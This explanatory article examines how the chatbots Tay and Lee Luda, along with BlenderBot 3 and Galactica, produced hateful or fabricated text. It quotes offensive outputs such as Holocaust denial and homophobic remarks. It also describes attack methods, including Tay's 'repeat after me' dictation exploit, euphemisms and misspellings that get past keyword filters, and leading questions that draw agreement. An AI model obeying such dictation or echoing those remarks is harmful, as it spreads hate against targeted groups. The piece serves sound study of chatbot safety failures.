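# Tay, Lee Luda, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica: how four early AI systems produced hateful or fabricated text

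## The four systems and how each produced text

Tay, Lee Luda, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica are AI systems that technology companies opened to the public between 2016 and 2022. Each drew protest within days or weeks because of what it wrote. The first three were chatbots, programs that converse in writing, and the complaints about them mostly concerned racist, homophobic or antisemitic remarks. Galactica wrote scientific text on request, and its users objected above all to fabrication, meaning fluent text that presents invented facts, papers or citations as real. The systems worked in rather different ways, so a hateful sentence from Lee Luda had a different origin from a made-up citation in Galactica, though people often tell the four stories as one in which a machine picks up bad language from the internet.

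### Who built them, and for whom

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps GroupMe and Kik on 23 March 2016 (Fortune, 2016). Microsoft wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology posted two days later, that it had made Tay to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. The company already ran XiaoIce, a chatbot in China with about 40 million users, and wanted to see whether the idea would work in a very different culture.

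Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, built Lee Luda (Iruda in some English sources). The chatbot launched on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, according to Pulse News' *Korea's controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021). Its persona was a 20-year-old female student. Luda provided company and did not perform tasks or look up information. *이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a set of university slides on Luda's technology, lists the goal of having more than a million people talk with it at length for over three years. Luda had more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an account of the Korean privacy regulator's decision on the case.

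Meta AI, the research division of the company that owns Facebook, released BlenderBot 3 as a free research demo on a public web page for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the demo was meant to collect real conversations, with users' permission, and use them to improve later versions. Researchers usually pay crowdworkers to talk to a chatbot and then train it on the results, but this gets expensive at scale, and paid workers may not talk about what ordinary users care about.

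Three months later Meta AI released Galactica, a model for scientists. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) argues that nobody can keep up with the scientific literature, since a single preprint server received an average of 516 papers a day in May 2022. The system was meant to help by writing literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes, and by suggesting citations. Meta offered a public demo and let anyone download the model.

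### Rules, retrieval and generation

Suppose a user types "My train is late again." What happens next depends on the method.

The oldest chatbots follow fixed rules. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes how ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, matched patterns in the user's sentence and substituted words. One rule might look for sentences of the form "My A is B" and answer "Why is your A B?", so "My train is late again" would produce "Why is your train late again?" A programmer wrote the template, and the user supplied everything else, including any insults.

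Lee Luda, in 2020, was a retrieval chatbot, which means it picked each reply from a stored collection of ready-made sentences called a response database. According to Yoon's slides, the software first fetched stored sentences that suited the meaning of the conversation so far, then selected the one that would best come next. The train message might bring back "Again?? Just take a taxi", which somebody had once typed to a friend. Luda's database held 100 million real messages that women in their twenties had sent on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. Scatter Lab separately used some 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages to train the software to choose among the replies in the database.

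The example shows the weakness of retrieval, since the user may have no money for a taxi. *Retrieve and Refine* (2018), a paper on combining the two methods, explains that the chatbot can only choose from a fixed set of replies and cannot adjust them to the situation. Still, in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the paper on the first BlenderBot, people found a small retrieval model more engaging than a small generative one in 67 percent of comparisons. Retrieval was therefore a reasonable choice for a start-up in 2020.

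A generative chatbot composes each reply word by word with a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the train message, the model computes how likely each possible next word is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The result might be "That's annoying, is it the same line as yesterday?" Nobody stored that sentence, so nobody could have read it before release. The same procedure can just as easily produce a fabrication, such as "The 8:15 has had signal trouble since Monday" when there has been no signal trouble.

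BlenderBot 3 added several steps to this procedure. It used a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each message, the model first generated a decision on whether to search the web and another on whether to consult notes from earlier in the conversation. If a search was needed, the model wrote the query, an outside search engine returned documents, and the model copied out a passage to guide the reply. For the train message, it might have skipped both the search and the notes, taken "train" as the topic and based its reply on that. It might also have saved a note such as "My train is often late."

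Galactica had no search step. Taylor and colleagues wanted to find out how well a model could perform using only its weights, or trained parameters, although they saw a strong case for adding retrieval in future work. Galactica continued whatever text the user supplied, so it might have treated "My train is late again" as the first line of a document and written the second. It produced citations in much the same way. Special markers set citations apart in the training text, and the model learned to predict which reference belonged in a given passage. A predicted reference, unlike a search result, may name a paper that nobody has written. Taylor and colleagues also note that a model storing facts in its weights may blend them together.

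Microsoft gave no details of Tay's AI techniques when it launched the bot. OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quotes Tay's web page, which named anonymised public data as the main source and also mentioned material by staff, including improvisational comedians. That description is compatible with retrieval, generation or a mixture of the two. Tay's "repeat after me" function looks like a simple rule. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that a user who tweeted the phrase at Tay could make it send out the accompanying message.

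### Where bad output gets in, and what a filter can catch

Bad output can enter through the training text, the response database, what users say in the conversation, and learning from users after release. The standard defence at all four points is a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a message as acceptable or not so that the system can block or replace it. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers trained partly on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for personal attacks. When such a classifier flags a message, the chatbot gives a stock answer or changes the subject. The classifier has to catch abuse without flagging so many harmless remarks that the chatbot becomes tiresome to talk to.

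Developers of generative chatbots tend to train them on text from places like Twitter and Reddit, and Dinan and colleagues warn that models can reproduce and even amplify the derogatory associations in such text. Developers can first screen the text with a classifier. Xu and colleagues tried removing single messages that the classifier flagged, and also removing everything by an author if it flagged more than 12 percent of that author's posts. The screening has to cover the huge body of text used in initial training. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, and cleaning only that set is too late. A model trained on clean text can still produce offensive replies, because models often copy what the user has just typed, and because it has had no training in how to respond to abuse.

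This kind of filter would have missed Galactica's main problem. Meta had already curated the training text, which was mostly 48 million scientific papers, and a classifier trained to spot insults will not flag a reference to a paper that does not exist.

The response database matters only for retrieval chatbots, where a hateful sentence in it can reach a user word for word. Because the database is finite, a classifier can check every sentence before release. Yoon lists easy filtering as an advantage of retrieval and the cost of curating the database as a disadvantage. Scatter Lab knew of the risk. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* quotes the company's statement that it had come across discriminatory terms during beta testing.

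But checking sentences one at a time misses some hateful replies. "I agree with you!" passes any filter that reads it alone, but it is hateful as a reply to a hateful statement. Dinan and colleagues, who give this example, call this the yea-sayer effect. To catch it, a classifier has to read the reply together with the message before it, during the conversation.

Offensive text can also enter through that conversation. A hostile user, a person who deliberately tries to make a system say something offensive or teach it to do so, can supply the words directly, as with "repeat after me", or ask questions that lead the chatbot towards them. BlenderBot 3 used a classifier to check the user's message and then its own draft reply. It also had a list of suspect keywords and canned answers on self-harm and medical topics. If the classifier or the keyword list flagged something, the chatbot changed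 the subject. BlenderBot 3 needed the check on its own drafts more than most chatbots because its web searches could bring in text written by someone other than the user.

Learning from users means changing a system's later replies on the basis of conversations held after release, either immediately or by later retraining. Unlike the previous case, in which a user goads a chatbot into an insult within one conversation, this kind of learning can change what other people read. Retraining gives the developer time to run a classifier over the collected conversations and remove the bad ones, while immediate learning requires a filter that catches bad messages as they arrive. BlenderBot 3 relied on later retraining. Shuster and colleagues state that the model "is not updated online" and that training happens in large batches. They also planned to judge users by their whole history, since someone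 who keeps provoking the chatbot is easier to recognise from many messages than from one.

Tay is the usual example of a system that learns quickly from its users, and *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes it as learning from its interactions with Twitter users. The evidence from launch week is weaker than this reputation suggests. Snopes (2016) quotes the official site's promise that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and Windows Central quotes a notice that Microsoft might keep conversations for up to a year to improve the service. Neither quotation establishes that one person's tweets changed Tay's replies to another person within hours.

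### Dates and outcomes

| System | Launch | Method | Harmful output | Time until the developer acted | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 23 March 2016 | Undisclosed; public data, staff-written material and a repeat function | Racist and misogynistic tweets | About 16 hours | Shutdown |
| Lee Luda | 23 December 2020 | Retrieval | Racist, homophobic and ableist remarks | 19 days to the announcement, 20 to the shutdown | Suspension, then relaunch in October 2022 |
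| BlenderBot 3 | Early August 2022 | Generation with web search and memory | Offensive replies, some of them antisemitic | No stop; changes after press reports in August 2022 | Demo kept online |
| Galactica | November 2022 | Generation from weights alone | Fabricated or wrong scientific text, some hateful text | Three days | Demo paused, weights still available |

Tay was offline by 24 March 2016 at the latest, since The Korea Times (2021) reports that Microsoft shut it down 16 hours after its release. Many accounts give 25 March as the shutdown date, but that is the day Microsoft apologized. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online briefly on 30 March during testing.

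VICE's *AI Chatbot Shut Down After Learning To Talk Like a Racist Asshole* reports that Scatter Lab announced Luda's suspension on Monday, 11 January 2021, and that the service went offline the next day. By that Friday, the company had decided to discard both the database and the conversation model, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. The Luda that returned was therefore largely a different system, and it generated its replies. Asia Economy's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* dates the official relaunch to 27 October 2022.

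Within a few months, Meta handled its two systems differently. It kept BlenderBot 3 running and made changes to it, but it withdrew the Galactica demo. This removed the easy way to use Galactica, although anyone who wanted the model could still get it, as The Conversation pointed out at the time.

The four incidents also left different kinds of evidence. Tay's remarks were public tweets that anyone could copy, and Microsoft mentioned "a vulnerability" in its apology without explaining it. Luda spoke in private chats, but its use of real people's messages led to rulings by a regulator and later a court, which include official findings about how Scatter Lab built it. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues released over 353,000 conversations from the BlenderBot 3 demo, along with more than 155,000 pieces of feedback in which users marked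 replies as good or bad. For Galactica, there is a technical paper with many strong benchmark scores, as well as many examples of nonsense that users got from the demo.

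## Tay: what the public record shows

Microsoft opened Tay to the public on Wednesday, 23 March 2016, and took it offline shortly after midnight. Tay posted more than 90,000 tweets in that time, and some of the worst became famous as screenshots. Many of the offensive tweets have a simpler explanation than learning, although people certainly tried to teach Tay to be racist.

### One day online and a brief return

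Tay had the persona of a 19-year-old American girl, and its early tweets were cheerful. Users of 4chan and 8chan, anonymous message boards known for trolling, soon took an interest. A Washington Post article preserved in the AI Incident Database partly attributes what followed to 4chan's /pol/ board (short for "politically incorrect"). IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes a 4chan post that urged readers to flood the bot.

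Time stamps on surviving posts suggest that /pol/ users provoked Tay more or less at random for nearly six hours. Then someone on Twitter discovered the "repeat after me" function, and about five minutes later another user posted instructions on /pol/. Kantrowitz's *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes other people joining in once they saw that it worked. So the effort was loosely organised, with public instructions and no fixed group of participants.

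Tay denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler and called for a race war. It also used offensive terms about a prominent female game developer (Ingram, 2016). Tay could caption photographs that users sent it. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) reports that Tay captioned a picture of a Nazi leader "swag alert". Its last tweet of the night said humans needed sleep. Microsoft's staff spent Thursday morning deleting offensive tweets, and some users protested against the editing under the hashtag #JusticeForTay.

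On Friday, 25 March, Microsoft apologised and, as BBC's *Tay* reported, took the bot off Twitter for the foreseeable future. Tay returned five days later. According to an encyclopedia article copied in the AI Incident Database, it posted a few tweets about smoking cannabis, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Because each of these tweets mentioned Tay's own username, they appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. The message looks like a stock notice for users who write too quickly, and Tay was probably sending it to itself.

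*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) describes Tay's return as the release of a "patched" version that misbehaved again. In an emailed statement reproduced by Snopes, Microsoft called the return an accident. Microsoft's account is more plausible, because a company deliberately relaunching the chatbot after its earlier failure would presumably have tested whether it could hold a conversation.

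### Copying on command

Reporters at The Verge searched through Tay's tweets the day after launch. *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) attributes many of the nastiest ones to users who dictated them with "repeat after me". These tweets carried Tay's name and picture, and anyone taking a screenshot could crop out the instruction.

Russell Thomas, a blogger who investigated the incident that week, argued that a programmer had written Tay's "repeat after me" function by hand, because a system trained on casual conversation would be unlikely to obey an order so exactly. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced the function to ALICE, a free chatbot that, like ELIZA, works from hand-written rules. He found a public collection of ALICE rules, derived from a 2001 version, with entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". He inferred that Microsoft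 had built part of Tay on ALICE or something like it and had failed to remove one of its rules before launch.

The ALICE rules Thomas found do not exactly match Tay's, though. In them, ALICE responds to "repeat after me" by declining to play word games, and when Thomas typed the phrase into a public copy of ALICE, it replied with only three dots. The command that made ALICE echo the user was "repeat this". If Tay's rule came from ALICE, Microsoft would have had to change it or start from another version. Thomas's find is good evidence that chatbot programmers had been writing rules of this kind for about fifteen years, but weaker evidence that Tay's rule came from ALICE. According to Wikipedia, it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built the function in or Tay acquired it.

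Rivas and colleagues write that Tay added each dictated phrase to its vocabulary, with no filter for unsuitable material. This would make dictation more serious than a childish trick, because one user's abuse could then surface in a conversation with somebody else. But they give no example of this happening. Thomas initially made the same claim, then withdrew it when he looked for cases and found none. If he was right, each dictated tweet required a hostile user to dictate it, and the dictation did not make Tay more racist as the day went on.

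### Replies that nobody dictated

Tay also gave offensive answers that nobody had dictated. In an example that The Verge repeats from The Guardian, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* includes an exchange in which another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied that "it was made up". When a writer for MIT Technology Review mentioned that Tay had failed to choose between Katy Perry's music and Taylor Swift's, Tay responded with a remark about rape.

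They could have come from other users' messages. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) describes Tay as a system designed to incorporate text from its conversations. On his site Ftrain, the writer Paul Ford says Tay copied bits of what people typed into a database of stock phrases and rearranged them later. That would make Tay similar to a retrieval chatbot, with a response database that strangers could keep adding to. Ford's account sounds plausible, but he gives no evidence for it.

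When Microsoft said Tay would get smarter with use, it may have meant that Tay would adapt to each user, not that it would learn from everyone. Walker (2016) quotes one of the developers as saying that Tay would get smarter in how it could speak "to you". The launch report in Fortune likewise mentions recording conversations so that Tay could tailor its speech to specific people. If so, a troll who corrupted Tay would have made it worse only in his own conversations.

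The answers could also have come from the text Microsoft used to build Tay. *TayAndYou*, an analysis by the machine learning blogger Smerity, argues that the bot was toxic before its public release. Smerity found that one witty-looking reply duplicated one somebody had posted a month earlier. He thinks most of the replies that drew attention, clever or offensive, were near-copies of old posts, and that Tay may not have learned anything after launch.

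A month-old post cannot have come from launch-day trolls, so the match is evidence that Tay could reproduce older text. But Smerity shows only one match, for a witty reply, not a hateful one, and gives no count of matches. He also says he is speculating about the model. His account could be true of some tweets, and the one based on user messages could be true of others. The Gervais answer, for instance, reads like a splice of unrelated phrases, and the part about Hitler could have come from old tweets or from messages that arrived that afternoon.

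Tay's inconsistency is some evidence against the idea that users changed it. The Verge found that over 15 hours Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also wrote that it loved feminism. Tay also praised Caitlyn Jenner, an American celebrity who had recently come out as transgender, in one tweet and insulted her in another. If hostile messages had pulled the whole system in one direction, its statements should have drifted that way. The contradictions suggest that Tay answered each message with whatever text seemed to fit, though a program that users had partly corrupted might also contradict itself.

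Many people believed they had seen such a drift because of a set of screenshots that began with "humans are super cool" and ended with praise for Hitler. The screenshots showed a handful of tweets to different people, picked from tens of thousands. Rivas and colleagues write that Tay went from the friendly tweet to one about hating everybody "in minutes", but in their own table the two are more than twelve hours apart. Tay may have been able to produce both kinds of tweet from the start.

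### What the screenshots leave out

Published counts of Tay's tweets range from more than 93,000 (Neff and Nagy, 2016) to more than 95,000 (IEEE Spectrum) and more than 96,000 (The Verge). None of these counts separates offensive tweets from harmless ones, so we cannot work out from the screenshots what share of the tweets were offensive. Newspapers could have found all the examples they printed whether 500 of 96,000 tweets were offensive (about one in 200) or 5,000 were (about one in 20).

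Counting Tay's hateful replies from archived tweets would be hard now. People took screenshots of the worst replies and ignored the dull ones, so screenshots overstate how common hateful replies were. The tweets left on Tay's timeline understate it, because Microsoft deleted many of the worst. Tay also talked to people on Kik and GroupMe, and those conversations were not public.

Finding out whether the model changed would take different evidence, such as Tay's answers to the same innocent question early and late in the day, asked from accounts with no history of abuse and often enough to rule out chance. Saved copies of the system from launch and shutdown would be better still. Microsoft may have had such copies, or at least logs, but outsiders had only the tweets. Researchers have since tested in the laboratory whether hostile users can poison a chatbot, but those experiments cannot establish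 what happened inside Tay.

### Peter Lee's apology

Microsoft explained the incident in several ways within two days. In its first statement, on Thursday, the company called Tay a "machine learning project" and said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". The same day, a spokesperson told eWeek that users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). On Friday, Peter Lee, head of Microsoft's research division, wrote in the company's apology that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

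Microsoft's explanation had shifted from learning to something closer to a security flaw. "Repeat after me" fits the later wording very well, since it was a specific weakness that a group of people had found and shared, and it affected what Tay posted rather than what it had learned. But Lee never named the vulnerability. He also wrote that AI systems feed off both positive and negative interactions with people, which suggests that learning played a part. Readers could find support for either explanation in the apology.

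Lee also defended the preparations, saying that Microsoft had implemented "a lot of filtering", run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Independent reports give some support to his claim about filtering. Kantrowitz reported in BuzzFeed News that, according to sources at Microsoft, Tay had filters for vulgarity, and Thomas noted a rule meant to deflect talk of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. A vulgarity filter is little use against Holocaust denial, which can be expressed without vulgar words. MIT Technology Review reported the view of Azeem Azhar, an AI commentator, that Microsoft should have given Tay stock answers for words such as "Holocaust" and "genocide" and stopped it from repeating comments.

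The stress tests are harder to judge because Lee did not say who the testers were or whether Microsoft had asked any of them to make Tay say something vile. He wrote that the tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", which sounds like checking that friendly people enjoyed talking to it. He added that the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a critical oversight about this particular attack. If Microsoft did ask testers to provoke Tay, it is surprising that none of them tried asking it to repeat a sentence.

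Lee took full responsibility "for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, gave Microsoft credit for owning the mistake, though she thought it should have known better. Lee's admission covers only the failure to predict one attack, not the decision to let Tay post without anybody reading its replies first. He also did not say when his staff noticed the problem or how many tweets were offensive.

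The apology describes neither Tay's model nor any learning after launch, and the launch website was also vague. Four years later, Rivas and colleagues were still reconstructing Tay's design from Lee's post, news articles and Neff and Nagy's study, which suggests they knew of no fuller account from the company.

### The comparison with XiaoIce

Lee's main evidence that Microsoft had reason for confidence was XiaoIce, which the company had released in 2014. Lee said XiaoIce had 40 million users, while Fortune's report on the day Tay launched said 15 million. A Santa Clara University article comparing the two bots quotes a New York Times description of young people turning to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job. Kantrowitz adds that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan and had never seen anything like the attack on Tay.

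A great many people talked to XiaoIce, another Microsoft chatbot, without a public scandal. But there are no reports of a determined effort to make XiaoIce offensive on the scale of the one aimed at Tay, so its record does not show how it would have responded. Chinese platforms also censor posts, so a user who got XiaoIce to say something outrageous about politics would have had trouble spreading it. On Twitter, people provoked Tay because everyone could see the outrageous things it said.

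It is also unclear how much software the two bots shared. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* describes Tay as a re-engineered XiaoIce, and Rivas and colleagues write that Microsoft based it on similar models, but neither work gives technical details. The bots did not share a language or a training text. Motherboard was unimpressed by Lee's comparison because Twitter was already notorious for abusive language. Twitter's chief executive had admitted in 2015 that the company dealt badly with trolls.

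### Whether Microsoft should have seen it coming

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky make the fullest case against Microsoft. They focus on what they call learning software, which is any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stays fixed once it goes on sale, so the company can usually trace a fault to a piece of code and repair it. Learning software keeps changing, and its developers cannot know in advance how it will behave. Miller and colleagues conclude that developers should expect surprises and take precautions before release. They had been giving this warning since 2008, and in 2011 they wrote that they preferred such systems to be "boringly predictable".

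Miller and colleagues argue that Microsoft's failure to predict the particular attack is no excuse, because the team should have expected that Tay might behave in ways they had not foreseen. They say Microsoft should have begun with volunteers in a controlled setting, regulated what they said to the bot, and recorded how its replies changed. They think a university review board would probably have rejected the experiment as Microsoft ran it. They also call for similar boards to review all learning software that deals with the public, for developers to be open about what they do not know, and for such software to get more testing and filtering than other software.

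Lee had already given Microsoft's answer in the apology, where he wrote that a company cannot fully predict how people will misuse a system without learning from mistakes, and that doing AI properly means working with many people, "often in public forums". This argument has some merit, because a few hundred consenting volunteers will not behave like thousands of anonymous strangers egging each other on. A controlled trial might have missed whatever produced the Gervais reply.

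Lee's answer works best for strange and subtle failures, and much of what went wrong with Tay was neither. Miller and colleagues assume that Tay was learning software, which the public evidence does not establish. If Thomas was right about the hand-written rule, their argument about unpredictable learning does not apply to the dictated tweets. That would reflect worse on Microsoft, because a fixed rule that publishes a stranger's words under the company's name is entirely predictable, and one tester trying to misuse Tay could have found the problem in an afternoon.

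The Washington Post (2016) published a short history of bots that had turned offensive before Tay. One example is IBM's question-answering system Watson, which picked up profanity after a researcher fed it the entire Urban Dictionary, a slang website. IBM's team had to remove the material. Segal (2016), writing for the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, thought Microsoft should probably have anticipated trouble, though he attributed the hatred itself to the users.

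Miller and colleagues also fault Microsoft for not watching Tay closely enough. They say that, at a minimum, people should have monitored Tay for the first 24 hours and stopped offensive replies before the public saw them. The attackers would then have had no audience and no way to know whether they were succeeding. Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, an average of 100 a minute. At five seconds a tweet, eight or nine people reading at any one time could have kept up with that average, with more needed for the busy hours. Tay would have answered a little more slowly, but Microsoft could have stopped the first dictated tweet it saw.

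## Lee Luda: what the chatbot said and where its sentences came from

Outsiders can only guess where Tay got the remarks that users hadn't dictated to it. The source of Lee Luda's replies is much clearer, because they were real people's private messages. Newspapers still reported that users had taught Luda to hate, as they had with Tay.

Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old student and made small talk in the slang and abbreviations of young Koreans. Choi and Hong (2021), in *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot “Iruda” Case and Its Implications*, add that it imitated the user's way of talking. They searched a large Korean news portal and found six articles about Luda from the nearly seven months before 8 January 2021, then 340 from the next five days. Users had discovered Luda much earlier than the press. Lee (2021), in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, reports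 that over 80 percent of them were teenagers.

### Harassment first, then hate speech

The first controversy was about what users did to Luda. On 30 December, a week after the launch, posts treating it as a sexual object appeared on Arca Live, a Korean online forum. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) mentions posts that promised to explain how to turn Luda into a sex slave. Choi's *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* reports that some users got around Scatter Lab's ban on sexual words with euphemisms.

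Kim Jong-yoon, Scatter Lab's chief executive, responded on the company's blog on 8 January. He wrote that he had expected this because the company's earlier services had shown that people say socially unacceptable things to an AI, regardless of the sex of the user or the character. Scatter Lab had blocked some keywords before launch and kept adding ones it had missed, but he did not think any list could stop every inappropriate conversation. Asked why Luda was a young woman, he said the company was considering both male and female chatbots and the female one had come out first. Lee Jae-woong, who founded the Korean web company Daum, thought the developers would have chosen a different age and gender if they had kept in mind how easily women of that age become targets of sexual harassment.

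By the next day people were arguing about what Luda said to its users. Lee Jae-woong posted a screenshot in which it expressed disgust at lesbians. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy* describes more exchanges. When asked what to do if someone is disabled, Luda replied that there was no choice but to die. It called the subway seats reserved for pregnant women disgusting and said that Black people looked creepy. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) also reports a racial slur and a hostile remark about trans people. Lee Jae-woong wanted Scatter Lab to suspend the service until Luda could pass at least a minimal test for hate and discrimination.

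Kim's defence did not really cover these remarks. It may be impossible to stop people from writing obscenities to a chatbot, but Scatter Lab had chosen the sentences Luda could send back.

On Monday, 11 January, the company apologised for the discriminatory remarks, said they did not reflect its views and announced the suspension. It had faced several complaints within one week, and researchers differ on which mattered most. Kim and Kim (2021), in *The Impact of Ethical Issues on Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, give hate speech against LGBT people as the primary reason for the suspension. Choi and Hong put more weight on the growing accusation that Scatter Lab had misused private messages. When they sorted the 340 articles by main topic, 112 were about the messages, 81 about discrimination and hate, 61 about sexual harassment and the rest about the suspension itself.

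### How the software picked a reply

According to Yoon's slides, Scatter Lab first trained a language model on chat messages alone, some 400 gigabytes of them by 2020. The model was trained to guess words hidden from a message and to judge whether messages were in the right order, which taught it what people tend to write next. The company also filled the response database, removing duplicates, low-quality messages and messages that did not suit the persona. According to Koo, Scatter Lab described the contents as individual, independent sentences, so each was stored without the conversation it came from.

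Suppose a user then wrote "What should we eat tonight?" The software converted that message and earlier ones, up to ten turns in all, into a list of numbers representing their meaning, which it used to fetch suitable stored sentences. A second component processed the conversation together with each candidate and scored how well that candidate would work as the next message. The software sent the sentence with the highest score. One of Yoon's slides illustrates this scoring with an earlier version of the model: "How about black bean noodles?" gets 0.9, "Whoa, me too!" gets 0.6 and "Well…" gets 0.01.

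The regulator's investigation supports this account. It found that Scatter Lab had programmed Luda to select one of the stored sentences from women in their twenties, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) reports that people also claimed names and banks had appeared in conversations. One would expect this from a program that sends old private messages.

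Scatter Lab tuned the scoring with SSA labels, which record whether a reply makes sense and is specific to the conversation. An insult can score well on both. If a user asks Luda why it dislikes somebody, "They give me the creeps" is sensible and specific, while "I don't really know" would fit almost any question and so is less specific. This scoring probably favoured strong opinions over evasive replies, though developers often want a chatbot to be evasive when a user brings up a minority group.

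### How an ordinary message becomes a hateful reply

Some of the stored sentences were probably hateful when their writers typed them, since people say things to a friend or partner that they would never post in public. If only one in 100,000 of the database's 100 million messages were openly hateful, there would be 1,000 of them. Assuming the screenshot is genuine, the reply with the racial slur must have come from an openly hateful message, because the slur names the group it insults. A search of the database for slurs before launch could have caught it.

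The reply about lesbians may have come from a message that had nothing to do with them. In the exchange that Choi reports, the user asked, "Why are you sensitive about lesbians? Why do you dislike them?" Luda answered that it really hated that, which seemed low-class and gave it goosebumps. The English version of the article puts the word "homosexuality" in brackets after "that", so the reply itself apparently never said what it was about. The woman who originally wrote the message could have been talking about a tattoo, and "no choice but to die" might have begun as a joke about failing an exam. Nobody outside the company can check, but a message expressing disgust at something else could become a homophobic reply when the user's question supplied the target.

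The scoring could also add prejudice. If the people whose messages Scatter Lab used for training often reacted to mentions of gay people with disgust, the model would have learned that a disgusted reply was likely.

The wording of the question also matters, because "Why do you dislike them?" assumes that Luda does. Friends rarely ask each other this unless they already know it's true, so in real chats the next message is usually a reason. A model that has learned from such chats will tend to score a reason higher than "But I don't dislike them." A user who asked Luda why it liked lesbians might well have received a warm answer, though I know of no one who tried this systematically.

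*Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes a longer example. A user told Luda to stop being a feminist, and it replied that it had been just about to stop. When he said that feminism was awful, it agreed and promised to keep that in mind. When he asked why it had been doing such a thing, it said it wanted his love. None of these replies contains an offensive word, and each would be harmless if the user had been talking about smoking. In response to his messages, however, they make Luda sound like a feminist who has just turned against feminism. This is the yea-sayer effect again, and retrieval is prone to it because so many stored messages express little more than agreement.

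A keyword filter would find no banned word here. In *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (채, 2021), an interview published that August, Kim gave the similar example of "I don't like that person", which is harmless in itself but can be discriminatory depending on what came before. He partly blamed the small size of the trial. Scatter Lab had picked its banned words from the conversations of some 2,000 testers (Choi and Hong say 1,500) over about six months, and then 820,000 people talked to Luda.

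More testers would have produced a longer list, which would have helped with slurs and euphemisms but less with deliberate misspellings. *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, a study by Song, Hong and colleagues of more than six million exchanges with another chatbot, SimSimi, describes such misspellings as a known weakness of automatic filters. A longer list would have done nothing about the feminism conversation. Scatter Lab could have blocked any user message containing the word "lesbian", but that would also have stopped a teenager from telling Luda that she was a lesbian.

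Luda's remarks are therefore poor evidence of what young Korean women think. Namgung Hoon, the head of Kakao Games, defended Luda as not guilty of embodying the prejudices of the younger generation. The messages no doubt contained some of those prejudices. But when the software took a sentence from one conversation and used it to answer a stranger's leading question, the sentence did not express its writer's opinion on the stranger's subject.

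### Whether users taught Luda to hate

A subheading in the Korea Herald's report said that Luda had been "taught hate speech". An article reposted by Listening2Lesbians as *South Korea AI chatbot pulled after it started hating lesbians* (2021) said that Luda began producing hate because it had "learned" from humans. Luda did learn from the people whose messages Scatter Lab used, but most readers would take the claim to mean the people chatting with Luda.

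Kim had already denied this on 8 January. He wrote that Luda would not learn immediately from its conversations with users. He did not know exactly how Microsoft had trained Tay, but it seemed to him that Tay had learned directly from users. Scatter Lab planned to have human labellers review the conversations first and mark what was acceptable. Hostile messages would then be useful as training examples of what Luda should recognise as bad.

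Kim had an interest in making Luda sound different from Tay, but the dates support his account. He expected the first results of this training in the first quarter of 2021, and the service went offline on 12 January. The regulator's description also suggests that Luda's replies came from KakaoTalk messages, and Yoon's diagram of the system shows no path from users' messages to the response database. Together, this is fairly strong evidence that Luda did not learn hate speech from its users, and much better than any evidence available for Tay.

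Scatter Lab helped create the confusion about where Luda's sentences came from. In its apology, the company called Luda "a childlike AI that has just started talking with people" and said there was still a lot to learn. A reader could easily conclude that Luda had picked up its offensive remarks from users, but Scatter Lab had supplied both the sentences and the software that chose among them.

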